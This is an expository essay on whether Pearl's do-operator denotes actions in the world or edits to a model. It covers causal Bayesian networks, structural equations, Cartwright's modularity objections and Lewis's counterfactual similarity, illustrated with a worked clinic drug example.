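# Does the do-operator describe actions in the world or operations in a model?

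## What a causal Bayesian network says, and what do(x) does inside it

A causal model describes mathematically how some quantities depend on others, for instance how recovery from an illness depends on a drug. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists build such models to predict what happens when somebody changes something. That is harder than predicting one quantity from another in a system that nobody has changed. If healthier people are more likely to take a drug, those who take it may recover more often than those who do not, even if the drug does nothing.

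Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, brought the do-operator notation into use in the 1990s. P(Y = y | X = x) is the ordinary conditional probability of y among the cases where X turned out to be x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y when something sets X to x, which is harder to predict.

The expression do(X = x) could refer to three things. It could be an edit to a model, in which we remove whatever determines X, set X to the constant x, and recompute. It could be an action in the world, such as giving a patient a pill. Or it could be a claim that the action will have the result that the edited model yields. Pearl's writing supports more than one reading. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, describes do(x) as "a mathematical operator" that simulates physical interventions. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and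 Causal Models*, the opening chapter of the book *Causality*, Pearl calls do(X = On) an "action", where X is the state of a garden sprinkler, and contrasts it with seeing that the sprinkler is on.

For many purposes, ignoring the distinction between a system and its model does no harm, and some authors do so deliberately. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, "generally dispense with the distinction". Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, insist on it, and their vocabulary is useful here. In their terms, an intervention is an operation inside a causal model that replaces the rule for one or more variables. An action is something that people do, or that happens, in the world and that may change the quantities under study.

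### The network and the formula

A causal Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of rules. The graph has one node per variable and arrows between nodes, and nobody who follows the arrows can get back to where they started. A variable's parents are the variables with an arrow pointing directly into it. Each variable has a rule, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The product of all the rules is a probability distribution over all the variables at once:

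P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's parents. This product is the observational distribution, which describes the system when nobody intervenes on it.

Nothing so far is causal. Anyone can factorise a joint distribution along any ordering of the variables, sensible or not. Causation comes in with a second formula. To get the distribution under do(X = x), delete the factor for X, put x wherever X appears in the other factors, and otherwise leave those factors alone:

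P(v | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X

This formula holds for every v in which X equals x, and every other v gets probability zero. Pearl calls it the truncated factorisation, and others call it the manipulation theorem. It is also implicit in the "G-computation formula" that the epidemiologist James Robins published in the 1980s. Leaving the other factors unchanged requires an assumption, modularity, which Pearl defends by treating each rule as a separate mechanism in the world.

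Suppose a clinic records three yes-or-no facts about each patient with some heart complaint. Z = 1 if the patient exercises regularly, X = 1 if the patient takes a certain drug, and Y = 1 if the patient recovers. Arrows run from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y. Half the patients exercise, so P(Z = 1) = 0.5. Exercisers look after themselves and mostly take the drug: P(X = 1 | Z) is 0.8 when Z = 1 and 0.2 when Z = 0. The chance of recovery is

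P(Y = 1 | X, Z) = 0.1 + 0.3X + 0.4Z

so the drug adds 30 percentage points and exercise adds 40.

| Exercises (Z) | Takes drug (X) | Share of all patients, undisturbed | Share among patients seen to take the drug | Share under do(X = 1) | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

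Among patients observed taking the drug, four in five exercise, so their recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. Under do(X = 1) the factor P(x | z) is removed, exercisers again make up half of the population, and the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. For X = 0 the bias runs the other way, with a recovery rate of 0.18 in the clinic's records and 0.3 under do(X = 0). The gap between takers and non-takers is therefore 54 points in the records, but the drug's effect in the model is only 30 points.

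Conditioning on X = 1 takes the rows of the undisturbed table with X = 1 and divides each row's probability by P(X = 1), which is 0.5. The do-formula takes the same rows but divides each by the probability that patients of that kind take the drug, which is 0.8 for exercisers and 0.2 for the rest. Dividing this way corrects for exercisers being more likely to take the drug.

In this example the observed difference exaggerates a real effect, but an observed difference can also point in the wrong direction. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients tend to have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But survival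 is 25% under do(X = 1), when everyone takes the drug, and 40% under do(X = 0), when no one does.

Authors define a causal Bayesian network in two ways, and the difference affects what do(X = x) refers to. Jørgensen and colleagues start from the graph and the rules and compute a distribution for every intervention, so the interventional distributions are outputs of the model. Pearl's chapter starts with a collection of distributions, one for each do(X = x), and states the conditions under which a graph is a causal Bayesian network for that collection. Each distribution must factorise along the graph, a variable set by the do-operator must have its set value with probability one, and every other variable must keep its old rule, given its parents. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, by Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, proves that these local conditions are equivalent to the truncated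 factorisation, so the algebra is the same under both definitions. But Pearl's definition requires somebody to supply the collection, and if experiments supply it, somebody must already have decided which experiment corresponds to which do(X = x).

### What structural equations add

Pearl prefers a more detailed model, called a structural causal model. It has one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value from its parents and from background factors that the model does not explain, and a probability distribution over those factors. For the clinic, let u be a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each patient, and let the patient recover exactly when u is below 0.1 + 0.3X + 0.4Z. This reproduces the recovery rule above, but the chance in recovery now comes entirely from u.

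Structural equations have a direction that ordinary algebraic equations lack. If y is the severity of a symptom and x the severity of a disease, y = βx + u and x = (y − u)/β are algebraically equivalent. As structural equations they differ, because the second makes the disease depend on the symptom. To apply do(X = x), one deletes the equation for X, writes X = x in its place and solves the altered model. Bareinboim and colleagues trace this procedure, which is older than the do notation, to the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo in 1943, and note that Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called it "wiping out" in 1960.

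The equations and the network make the same predictions about interventions here, and both give 0.6 for do(X = 1). The equations can also answer questions about particular cases, such as whether a patient who exercised, took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a three-step procedure for this. The first step uses the evidence to update the background factors. Since the patient recovered, u was below 0.8. The second step changes the model by setting X = 0, which lowers the patient's threshold to 0.5. The third step calculates the probability that the patient would still have recovered, which is the chance that u is below 0.5 given that it is below 0.8, or 0.625.

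The network alone does not fix that number. If instead one background factor governs recovery with the drug and a separate, independent one governs recovery without it, every rule in the network stays the same but the answer drops to 0.5. Bareinboim and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which treatment and survival are both fair coin tosses and every randomised trial shows no effect. One model that fits implies that a treated patient who died would certainly have died anyway, while another that fits equally well implies that the patient would certainly have lived without the treatment.

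So structural equations can express more than networks can. But they do not help determine what do(X = x) refers to, because changing an equation is an operation in a model, just as deleting a factor is. Jørgensen and colleagues use networks for convenience and think their argument applies equally to structural models.

### Kinds of intervention

An intervention replaces the rules of one or more variables and leaves every other variable's rule unchanged. Setting a variable to a constant is a special case. A single-node intervention changes the rule of one variable, and a multi-node intervention changes several.

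An intervention is perfect if the new rules do not depend on the parents. *Causal Structure Learning* (2022) notes that a perfect intervention can still set a value at random, and that the do-operator is the case where the value is constant. If a coin toss decides who takes the drug in the clinic's model, Z no longer affects X, and the probability of recovery is 0.6 among those who take it and 0.3 among those who do not. These are the same probabilities as under do(X = 1) and do(X = 0), which is why people treat a randomised trial as a measurement of them.

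A soft intervention changes the rule that sets a variable, but the variable still depends on its parents. For example, the rule might change so that 90% of exercisers and 40% of the others take the drug, perhaps because it has become cheaper. Exercise still affects who takes it, and overall recovery rises from 45% to 49.5%. In the biological examples in *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024), knocking out a gene corresponds to a perfect intervention, and silencing it, which reduces its activity, corresponds to a soft one.

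The terminology is inconsistent. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) lists hard, surgical, ideal, independent and structural as other names for perfect interventions, and dependent and parametric as other names for soft ones. Some authors use "soft" for any change of rule, including perfect interventions. Authors also disagree about how much an intervention may change. Pearl's chapter represents the policy "turn the sprinkler off if it rains" by adding an arrow from rain to sprinkler. Jørgensen and colleagues do not consider interventions that change the graph, and they do not count a change of rule as an intervention if it leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

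A multi-node intervention changes the rules for more than one variable at once. If one new rule in the clinic's model sets X to 1 and another raises the share of exercisers from 0.5 to 0.8, recovery is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72, the same as among patients who chose the drug for themselves. Researchers do not always know how many rules an experiment has changed. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for learning causal graphs from experimental data, treats the targets of each experiment as unknown and estimates them from the same data as the graph.

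### Opposite arrows, same data

The rules of a network multiply out to a single observational distribution, but that distribution does not generally determine the arrows. Jørgensen and colleagues use an example with two variables, A and B, which follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. In one network that fits, A causes B, where A has mean zero and variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1. In another, B causes A, where B has mean zero and variance 2, and A equals half of B plus independent noise of variance one half. No amount of undisturbed data can distinguish the two networks, but they predict different results under do(B = 5). The mean of A stays at zero if A causes B, and becomes 2.5 if B causes A.

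Thomas Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two graphs fit the same set of distributions if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same "v-structures", places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third. Reversing some arrows therefore changes which distributions a graph fits. In Pearl's sprinkler example, the season affects both rain and the sprinkler, either of which wets the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Reversing the arrow from season to rain gives a graph that fits just as well, even though rain does not cause the season. Reversing the arrow from rain to wet pavement does not, because it removes the v-structure at the pavement.

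The clinic's graph links every pair of variables, so it has no v-structures, and all six ways of directing its three arrows without a loop fit the records equally well. One of them reverses the arrow between exercise and the drug; perhaps the drug gives patients the energy to exercise. Its rules are P(X = 1) = 0.5, P(Z = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 and P(Z = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2, with the recovery rule as before. It predicts a recovery rate of 0.72 under do(X = 1), compared with 0.6 for the original graph, because the extra exercise now counts as part of the drug's effect. Models in which recovery influences who takes the drug predict 0.45, the overall recovery rate.

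Larger models have the same problem. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every structural causal model there is another with the same observational distribution and a different prediction for some intervention. Background knowledge helps us choose between such models, especially knowledge of which event came first. Without it, we can tell them apart only by their predictions about interventions, so the obvious next step is to intervene and check those predictions.

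*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) introduces the do-notation as a concise syntax for a joint model of disturbed and undisturbed settings. It adds that the arrows match what people ordinarily call causation if the results agree with what we would expect from interventions "in the real system". That condition is reasonable, but it uses "intervention" to mean something people carry out, and neither it nor the formula specifies which of their actions should count.

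Suppose the clinic gives the drug to every patient and 72% recover. A doctor who thinks the drug makes people exercise will take this as confirmation. A colleague who thinks exercisers seek out the drug had predicted 60% for do(X = 1), but can reply that the nurses who handed out the pills also talked to the patients and got more of them exercising, so the clinic changed two rules, one for the drug and one for exercise. For that intervention, the colleague's model gives 72%. The truncated factorisation has factors for exercise, the drug and recovery, but none for the nurses or how the pills reached the patients, so neither doctor can work out from it whether what the clinic did was do(X = 1).

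## Pearl's account: do(x) replaces one mechanism and leaves the rest alone

The two doctors disagree about which of the clinic's mechanisms change when it gives everybody the drug, and on Pearl's account of do(X = x), that is the right thing to disagree about. Pearl treats a clinic, a circuit or an economy as a set of separate mechanisms, one for each variable. The expression do(X = x) stands for replacing the mechanism that determines X and leaving the others unchanged.

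In a structural causal model, each mechanism has its own equation. Pearl describes the equation for a variable X as a physical process in which "Nature examines the current values" of the other variables and sets X accordingly. When someone else sets X, that equation no longer determines its value, which is why Pearl replaces it with X = x. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017), Pearl calls this replacement a "mini-surgery" and defines it as the minimal change that establishes X = x and leaves the rest of the model intact. Pearl offers it as a replacement for the comparisons between possible worlds that the philosopher David Lewis used.

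In *Axioms of causal relevance*, Galles and Pearl (1997) illustrate the idea with a logic circuit in which an OR gate normally sets the voltage at some point. If an engineer connects that point to ground, its voltage stays at zero whatever the gate's inputs are. In the model, "output = 0" replaces the equation for that gate. The equations for the other gates stay the same because the engineer has not touched those gates.

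Pearl wants the parts of a model to correspond to something physical. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the link between a variable and its parents represents a "stable and autonomous physical mechanism", where autonomy means that one could conceivably change this mechanism without changing the rest. Someone who turns the garden sprinkler on and keeps it on has installed a new mechanism "in which the season has no say". Deleting the link from season to sprinkler in the model is supposed to represent that physical change.

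Galles and Pearl defend replacing a single equation by pointing to how people understand instructions. In their example, a child told to clean his face will not ask for a razor or jump into a swimming pool. But the child has to know about washcloths, razors and pools to pick the sensible method, and a model with one variable for the state of his face contains none of these.

The do-operator deliberately leaves out how an action is carried out. Galles and Pearl note that control theory and decision analysis give each action its own name, whereas their scheme names an action after whatever it makes true, as in "raise taxes" or "make him laugh". This lets the modeller describe each mechanism once, in its normal state, and then predict the effects of a huge number of combinations of actions without listing them. But different ways of making the same thing true share a name, so posting the pills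 to patients and having a nurse hand them over are both do(X = 1).

The notation also requires a definite value. Pearl's 2017 paper gives "paint the wall either green or purple" and "exercise at least 30 minutes daily" as policies that are not simple interventions, because neither supplies a single constant to replace the deleted equation. To evaluate them, someone must first specify how often people would choose each permitted option.

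### Haavelmo's experiments

The practice of reading an equation as a claim about an experiment comes from econometrics. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, presents it as Haavelmo's answer to a puzzle about pairs of equations such as

y = ax + ε₁

x = by + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ stand for everything the equations leave out. Suppose y is a country's consumption and x its income. People spend more when they earn more, and they earn more when others spend. The puzzle is what the number a means.

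The slope from regressing consumption on income differs from a. Consumption and income move together partly because income responds to consumption, and the regression cannot separate the two directions. If ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and have the same variance, solving the two equations together gives a regression slope of (a + b)/(1 + b²), which is 0.8 when a and b are both 0.5.

Haavelmo solved this in 1943 by imagining a government that controls income. The second equation then no longer applies, consumption follows the first equation alone, and each extra unit of income adds 0.5 units of consumption. So the coefficient a describes the result of an experiment, and in Pearl's notation it is the slope of the average of Y under do(X = x). A year later Haavelmo generalised the point, writing that economists who set up a system of equations have in mind "some actual experiment, or some design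 of an experiment", which they could at least imagine arranging.

The idea took a long time to gain acceptance. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger maintained that ax is the expected value of Y "if x were fixed". The statistician Nanny Wermuth objected that it cannot be, because ax differs from the average of Y among cases where X equals x. Both cited Haavelmo. Pearl thinks both were correct, because the equation has a meaning that the joint distribution of X and Y does not contain.

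Haavelmo also explained how to calculate the effect of a policy, such as a government using its spending to hold national income constant. He left the equations for consumption and private investment alone and added a term for government spending to the income equation, adjusted to keep income constant. Strotz and Wold's "wiping out", in 1960, removed the income equation altogether, and Pearl and others later translated this into deleting the arrows that point into a variable. In *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo*, James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto develop a rival version of Haavelmo's method and discuss the limitations of relying on graphs alone. They keep the arrows into the variable and split the ones that leave it, which Pearl says yields the same equations and implications.

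Haavelmo's 1943 model, though, includes the government's spending, the means by which it controls income. Strotz and Wold's 1960 model, from which the do-operator descends, includes only the controlled income. Pearl remarks that Haavelmo was more interested in simulating how a government would implement a policy than in an idealised randomised experiment.

### Three conditions on a family of distributions

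Pearl's definition of a causal Bayesian network in *Causality* starts with a family of distributions, one for each possible intervention, and does not mention surgery. In the clinic's example there are 27, because an intervention can leave each of the three variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Every distribution must factorise along the graph, give each set variable its set value, and keep every other variable's rule. The third condition expresses modularity in terms of probabilities, and applies only where the parents' values are compatible with the intervention.

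For do(X = 1), the second condition requires that every patient in the clinic's family member takes the drug. If exercise influences who takes the drug, the third condition requires that half the patients still exercise and that recovery remains at 0.8 for exercisers on the drug and 0.4 for other patients on it, which gives an overall rate of 0.6. If the arrow instead runs from the drug to exercise, the third condition requires that 80% of patients exercise under do(X = 1). If the figure in the family is 50%, the graph with that arrow fails the third condition and is not a causal Bayesian network for this family, even though it fits the clinic's undisturbed records perfectly.

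The conditions let us write down the clinic's 27 distributions with seven probabilities instead of 37 separate numbers. Those seven make up the network's rules: one for exercise, two for the drug and four for recovery.

Pearl derives two further properties. First, a variable has the same probabilities whether we see its parents take certain values or set them to those values. Exercisers who take the drug recover 80% of the time in the records, and so do patients who are made to exercise and take it. Second, once we have set all of a variable's parents, setting other variables does not affect it. If the pavement is wet and stays wet, turning off the sprinkler will not make it less slippery.

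Jørgensen and colleagues compute the family from the graph and its rules, so it meets the three conditions automatically. On their definition, each of the two doctors therefore has a causal Bayesian network, and at least one of the networks makes false predictions about what happens when the clinic sets X. Under Pearl's definition, the doctors' two graphs must share one family, which can fit at most one of them. Pearl's definition thus makes interventions part of what it means for a graph to be causal.

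Pearl defines each member of the family as the distribution "resulting from the intervention", which could refer to an intervention in the world or in a model. In *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, Bareinboim and colleagues, including Pearl, write that the concept of intervention "precedes any graphical notion", which suggests that the family comes before the graph, perhaps from experiments. But Galles and Pearl define the effect of the action do(X = x) as whatever the altered model yields. I think the phrase refers to the world in *Causality*, because the definition would constrain nothing if each graph could supply its own family.

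### Choosing, observing and testing

Pearl also argues from decision-making that do(X = x) must differ from conditioning on X = x. *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, the fourth chapter of *Causality* (Pearl 2013), distinguishes an act, which an observer sees from outside and can treat as evidence, from an action, which the person deciding sees from inside as an option. People who visit a doctor are more likely to be seriously ill, so an observer may infer something about a person's health from the visit. But a person deciding whether to go should not stay home to improve the odds of being healthy. Pearl's 2017 paper adds that people who confused the two would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

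In the clinic example, confusing conditioning with intervening can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a patient values recovery at 100 and counts the drug's side effects as a loss of 40. Judging by the recovery rates in the records, the patient should take the drug, because taking it is worth 72 − 40 = 32 and refusing it is worth 18. With the probabilities under do(X = x), taking it is worth 60 − 40 = 20 and refusing it is worth 30. The second answer is right because both groups do better without the drug. Refusing it is worth 50 against 40 for exercisers, and 10 against 0 for everyone else. A doctor who relied on the records would recommend the drug only to patients who had not said whether they exercised.

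"Action" in this pair of terms is narrower than in the usage of Jørgensen and colleagues, who include things that merely happen. Pearl also doesn't require somebody who can make the choice. In *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020), he defends writing an equation in which earthquakes cause damage, though nobody assigns earthquakes. The view from inside explains why the arrows into X should be removed, since a person who is still deciding cannot treat the decision as evidence of its own causes. It does not explain why everything else should stay the same. For example, a patient who decides to take the pill may feel encouraged and start jogging.

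Experiments can check that second part. According to Pearl's 2013 paper, randomising X can in principle test predictions about the average effects of setting X, since the recovery rate in each arm should equal the model's prediction for do(X = 1) or do(X = 0). The three conditions allow more detailed checks, since the share of exercisers in each arm should match the share in the undisturbed clinic, and recovery among exercisers on the drug should still be 80%. Bareinboim and colleagues say that controlled experiments can in principle test each assumption, and that if an assumption is false, predictions from the graph will be wrong for some interventions.

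Experiments cannot test claims about what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug, because nobody can go through the same illness twice. In Haavelmo's linear model, experiments can refute the assumption that the effect is linear, but not the assumption that it is the same for every individual.

In 2015 the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth thought it unlikely that "a virtual intervention on a probability distribution" accurately represented an intervention in a real situation. Pearl replied that the operator acts on a model of how the data arise, not on a distribution, and that the do-calculus, a set of rules for manipulating expressions with do, formally represents interventions in the real world. He invited them to test it on problems whose answers they already knew, or on a computer simulation. Pearl is right that the operator acts on a model rather than a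 distribution. The simulation is weaker evidence for his second claim, because the person who writes the program also decides which line to overwrite. It can confirm that the calculus gets the right answer for an edit to a program, but not that giving people pills resembles such an edit.

Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that, in a real experiment, the only way to tell whether the experimenter carried out the intended intervention without side effects is to check whether the results obey the truncated factorisation. If 80% of the patients are exercising after the clinic gives everybody the drug, the arrow between exercise and the drug may point the wrong way, or the nurses may have changed two mechanisms. We therefore have to use the same three conditions to test both the graph and the experiment.

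### Cartwright's toaster

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems generally have parts that can vary separately. In *Modularity* (2001), she distinguishes two versions of the claim that they do. The first is that for any effect, there could be another system with all the same laws except those for that effect. The second is that each effect within the existing system has its own cause, which can change that effect without directly changing any other. Cartwright sees no grounds for assuming the first but argues mainly against the second, and she names Pearl among the authors who treat modularity as universal.

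The main example is a well-made toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. The circuit powers a magnet, which pulls a catch, which releases a lever, which pushes the toast rack open. The lever causes the rack to move, but the rack is bolted to the lever, so no further cause can move the rack alone. Cartwright objects to counting the bolting itself as such a cause, because that confuses the causal laws at work in a toaster with the reason the toaster has those laws.

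A second example is a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a cover that nobody can penetrate without disturbing every step at once. If modularity were a condition on causation, either nobody could build such a device or the steps inside it would not cause one another. Cartwright finds both conclusions odd. Under this condition, whether C causes E would also depend on how C comes about, when one would expect it to depend on how C is related to E.

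Cartwright's 2007 book *Hunting Causes and Using Them* extends the case to a car's carburettor, where the shape of one chamber fixes several causal relationships, so an engineer cannot alter one without altering others. Cartwright also objects that real policies are not introduced by "a precision incision". In Pearl's models, forcing a variable to take the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing else. In the clinic, this would mean that a programme to give everyone the drug makes no difference to patients who were already taking it. But if the programme comes with leaflets and appointments, it might well change how much those patients exercise.

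In *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, Pearl (2007) first answers that surgery does not require modularity. Surgery is a symbolic operation, so one can always change an equation on paper, whether or not anyone has the technology to change the corresponding mechanism. Pearl says that no law or campaign can stop people smoking, but governments can stop cigarette advertising. Scientists may still define the effect of smoking on cancer as the result of an imaginary surgery, and they can sometimes infer it from feasible experiments. In the simplest case, where advertising affects cancer only through smoking and all effects are linear, the effect of smoking on cancer equals the effect of an advertising ban on cancer divided by the ban's effect on smoking.

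This answer protects the mathematics, but it makes do(X = x) only an operation on a model. Pearl accepts this, and says that whether quantities defined this way relate to physically possible changes is "a totally different question", which needs a formal description of the available interventions. This position is hard to reconcile with the "physical mechanism" of *Causality*, unless "conceivable" in the definition of autonomy is read very broadly.

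Pearl's second answer is that most economic systems are modular, because one can overrule an equation without altering its parameters. Two falling objects have the same acceleration, g, and nobody can change gravity for only one of them, but a hand can catch one while the other keeps falling. An engineer can use a regulator to hold the gas flow in a carburettor constant without changing the chamber's shape. Pearl says he has never seen an economic system that is not modular in this sense.

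The falling objects make the reply look easier than it is, because nothing connects them. If a rigid rod joined them, a hand that stopped one would stop the other. The toaster is more like the joined objects. Someone who holds the rack down also holds the lever down, but a model with an arrow from lever to rack wrongly predicts that the lever will move. If the bolts are removed first, someone can hold the rack down while the lever moves, as the model predicts. Pearl can describe removing the bolts as the surgery, since it replaces the mechanism that moves the rack. For Cartwright, the bolts help give the toaster its laws, and without them it has different laws. Still, the toaster without bolts is an example of the first kind of modularity, which is closer to what Pearl needs. The toaster does show that holding the rack down, the most natural way to keep it from moving, does not match do(rack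 = down).

The third answer deals with real policies, which change several mechanisms at once. Pearl proposes to analyse them as combinations of simple interventions. He compares these interventions to pure chemical elements, which do not occur in nature but help explain alloys and compounds. The 2014 paper on Haavelmo adds a rule for side effects. If a policy I is meant to raise X but also disturbs other variables, the query should be do(I), with the side effects specified, rather than do(X = x). Pearl gives the same reply to the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1976 blamed the failures of large economic models on equations that changed when policy changed. In Pearl's view, whoever poses a query has to specify it properly, and the model is not to blame for a badly specified one.

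The doctor who predicted 60% could appeal to this rule, since the model gives 72% for a query that includes the extra exercise. But the clinic only wanted to know what would happen if it gave everyone the drug. To include the exercise in the query, someone would have had to know in advance that the nurses would talk to the patients.

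## Lewis's similarity between worlds, and why Pearl thinks it unnecessary

Pearl leaves it to the person asking a question to specify what else will change. But people who ask "what would happen if everybody took the drug?" seldom list the side effects and still expect an answer. Philosophers had a general theory of such questions before Pearl introduced the do-operator. Robert Stalnaker published one version in 1968, and David Lewis developed another in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*.

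The theory covers sentences of the form "if A were so, C would be so", which philosophers call counterfactuals because A is usually false. It orders possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have gone, by how close they are to ours. The sentence is true if C holds in the closest worlds in which A holds. Stalnaker assumes there is always a single closest world in which A holds. As Halpern (2011) explains in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, Lewis lets several worlds tie, and then C must hold in all of them.

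Lewis illustrates the theory with a party that Otto, Anna and Waldo all missed. If Otto had come, it would have been lively. If Otto and Anna had both come, it would have been dreary. If Waldo had come as well, it would have been lively again. All three sentences can be true together, which rules out the simpler theory that the first means the party is lively in every possible world where Otto comes. On that theory, the party would also be lively in the worlds where Anna comes too, and the second sentence would be false. On Lewis's theory, the first sentence is about the closest world where Otto comes, and in that world Anna still stays at home. We consider the more distant worlds where she comes only when the if-clause mentions her.

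A structural causal model can produce the same pattern if each guest has a variable and an equation determines the mood of the party from who is there. Then do(Otto = 1) leaves Anna at home, and do(Otto = 1, Anna = 1) does not. In the model, Anna stays at home in the first case because no arrow runs from Otto to Anna, whereas Lewis's explanation is that a world where she stays at home is more like ours.

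### Nixon's button

In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine objected that Lewis's similarity theory gives the wrong answer to some easy questions. Suppose President Nixon had a working button that would launch a nuclear attack, and never pressed it. Most people would accept that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it, a wire fails and life goes on as before is far more similar to ours than a world in ruins. The theory then seems to imply that if Nixon had pressed the button, nothing much would have happened.

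In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) replied that closeness is not similarity at first glance. Lewis ranked what matters, in this order:

1. avoiding big, widespread and varied violations of our laws of nature;
2. having as much of space and time as possible match our world exactly;
3. avoiding small, local violations of law;
4. approximate similarity, which counts for little or nothing.

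If our laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together guarantee that Nixon does not press the button. A world in which he presses it must therefore differ from ours in its past or contain a violation of our laws, which Lewis calls a miracle. There are four main candidates for the closest such world.

| What happens | Miracles | Exact match with our world |
|---|---|---|
| The past differs all the way back, so that Nixon presses the button lawfully | None | At no time |
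| A few neurons misfire, Nixon presses the button and war follows | One small | The whole past until just before |
| The same, but the signal dies in the wire and there is no war | Two small | The same past, and only a rough match afterwards |
| The same, but every trace of the press also vanishes | One small, one enormous | All of history except a short gap |

On Lewis's ranking, the second world is closest to ours. It has a miracle that the first lacks, but it matches our entire past, which counts for more. The fourth world matches even more of our history, but only through a huge miracle. Fine's scenario is the third world. After the signal dies, Nixon still remembers pressing the button and his fingerprint remains on it, so the match with our later history is only approximate and counts for almost nothing, while the second miracle counts against it.

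The same ranking is supposed to explain why we seldom reason backwards from a counterfactual. *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss 2003) gives the example of someone holding a glass. If they dropped it now, it would later hit the ground, but we don't usually conclude that earlier events would have been different. Philosophers call a counterfactual "backtracking" if it says the past would have been different. According to Lewis, such counterfactuals are usually false because a small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, whereas only a huge one could make it converge again.

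Lewis's method was to start from counterfactuals we already accept and look for weights that give a ranking that agrees with them, rather than to think about similarity in the abstract. So the Nixon verdict isn't independent evidence for the theory. The evidence is that one short list of weights agrees with a wide range of verdicts, without a new weight for each example. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, raises the broader objection that there are structural problems with both "the most" and "similar" in the phrase "most similar worlds".

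### Similarity as an afterthought

In *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, Pearl calls Lewis's priorities "rather post-hoc" and says they still lead to counterintuitive conclusions. He also calls Lewis's attempt to explain causes through counterfactuals somewhat circular, because the similarity measure has to respect our ideas about causal laws. It is fair to call the priorities post hoc, and Lewis more or less concedes this. The charge of circularity is weaker, since the four priorities mention laws and matching facts but not causes.

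Pearl instead uses the three-step procedure from the clinic example, and illustrates it with a firing squad. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. The model has an equation for each step. Suppose the prisoner is dead, and we ask whether he would have lived if rifleman A had not shot. Since the prisoner is dead, somebody shot, so the captain signalled and the court gave the order. We then replace the equation for A with "A does not shoot". The captain still signals and B still shoots, so we can conclude that the prisoner would still have died without comparing worlds.

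Changing the equations also explains a contrast that philosophers of language have discussed since the 1970s. Most people accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In Pearl's analysis, we evaluate the first sentence by keeping what we know, including that Kennedy was killed, and adding that Oswald didn't kill him. For the second, we change the model so that Oswald doesn't shoot, and recompute whether Kennedy dies.

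A model of Nixon's button needs only three variables: whether Nixon presses it, whether the wire works, and whether war follows. War follows if Nixon presses the button and the wire works. In fact the wire works and Nixon doesn't press. The intervention do(press = 1) replaces only the equation for pressing and leaves the wire as it is, so war follows. Fine's scenario, in which the wire fails, requires changing the wire too, and Pearl rejects it because that change isn't needed to get the button pressed.

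This answer depends on what the modeller put in the model. Suppose officers would have cut the wire as soon as they saw Nixon reach for the button. Then the model needs an arrow from the button to the wire, and do(press = 1) yields no war. Lewis tried to derive such verdicts from laws and particular facts, while Pearl starts with a description of the mechanisms. Pearl's method is much easier to use, partly because he assumes some of what Lewis wanted to explain.

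In *Causality*, Pearl replaces Lewis's miracles with the "mini-surgeries" do(X = x), and says that similarities "may be read into the do(·) operator as an afterthought". Once we have solved the altered equations, we can call the result the closest world, but we do not need an ordering of worlds to find it. Jørgensen and colleagues think that similarity comes back when someone has to decide which actions match which interventions. Luke Glynn has also used miracles in an account of which events count as interventions.

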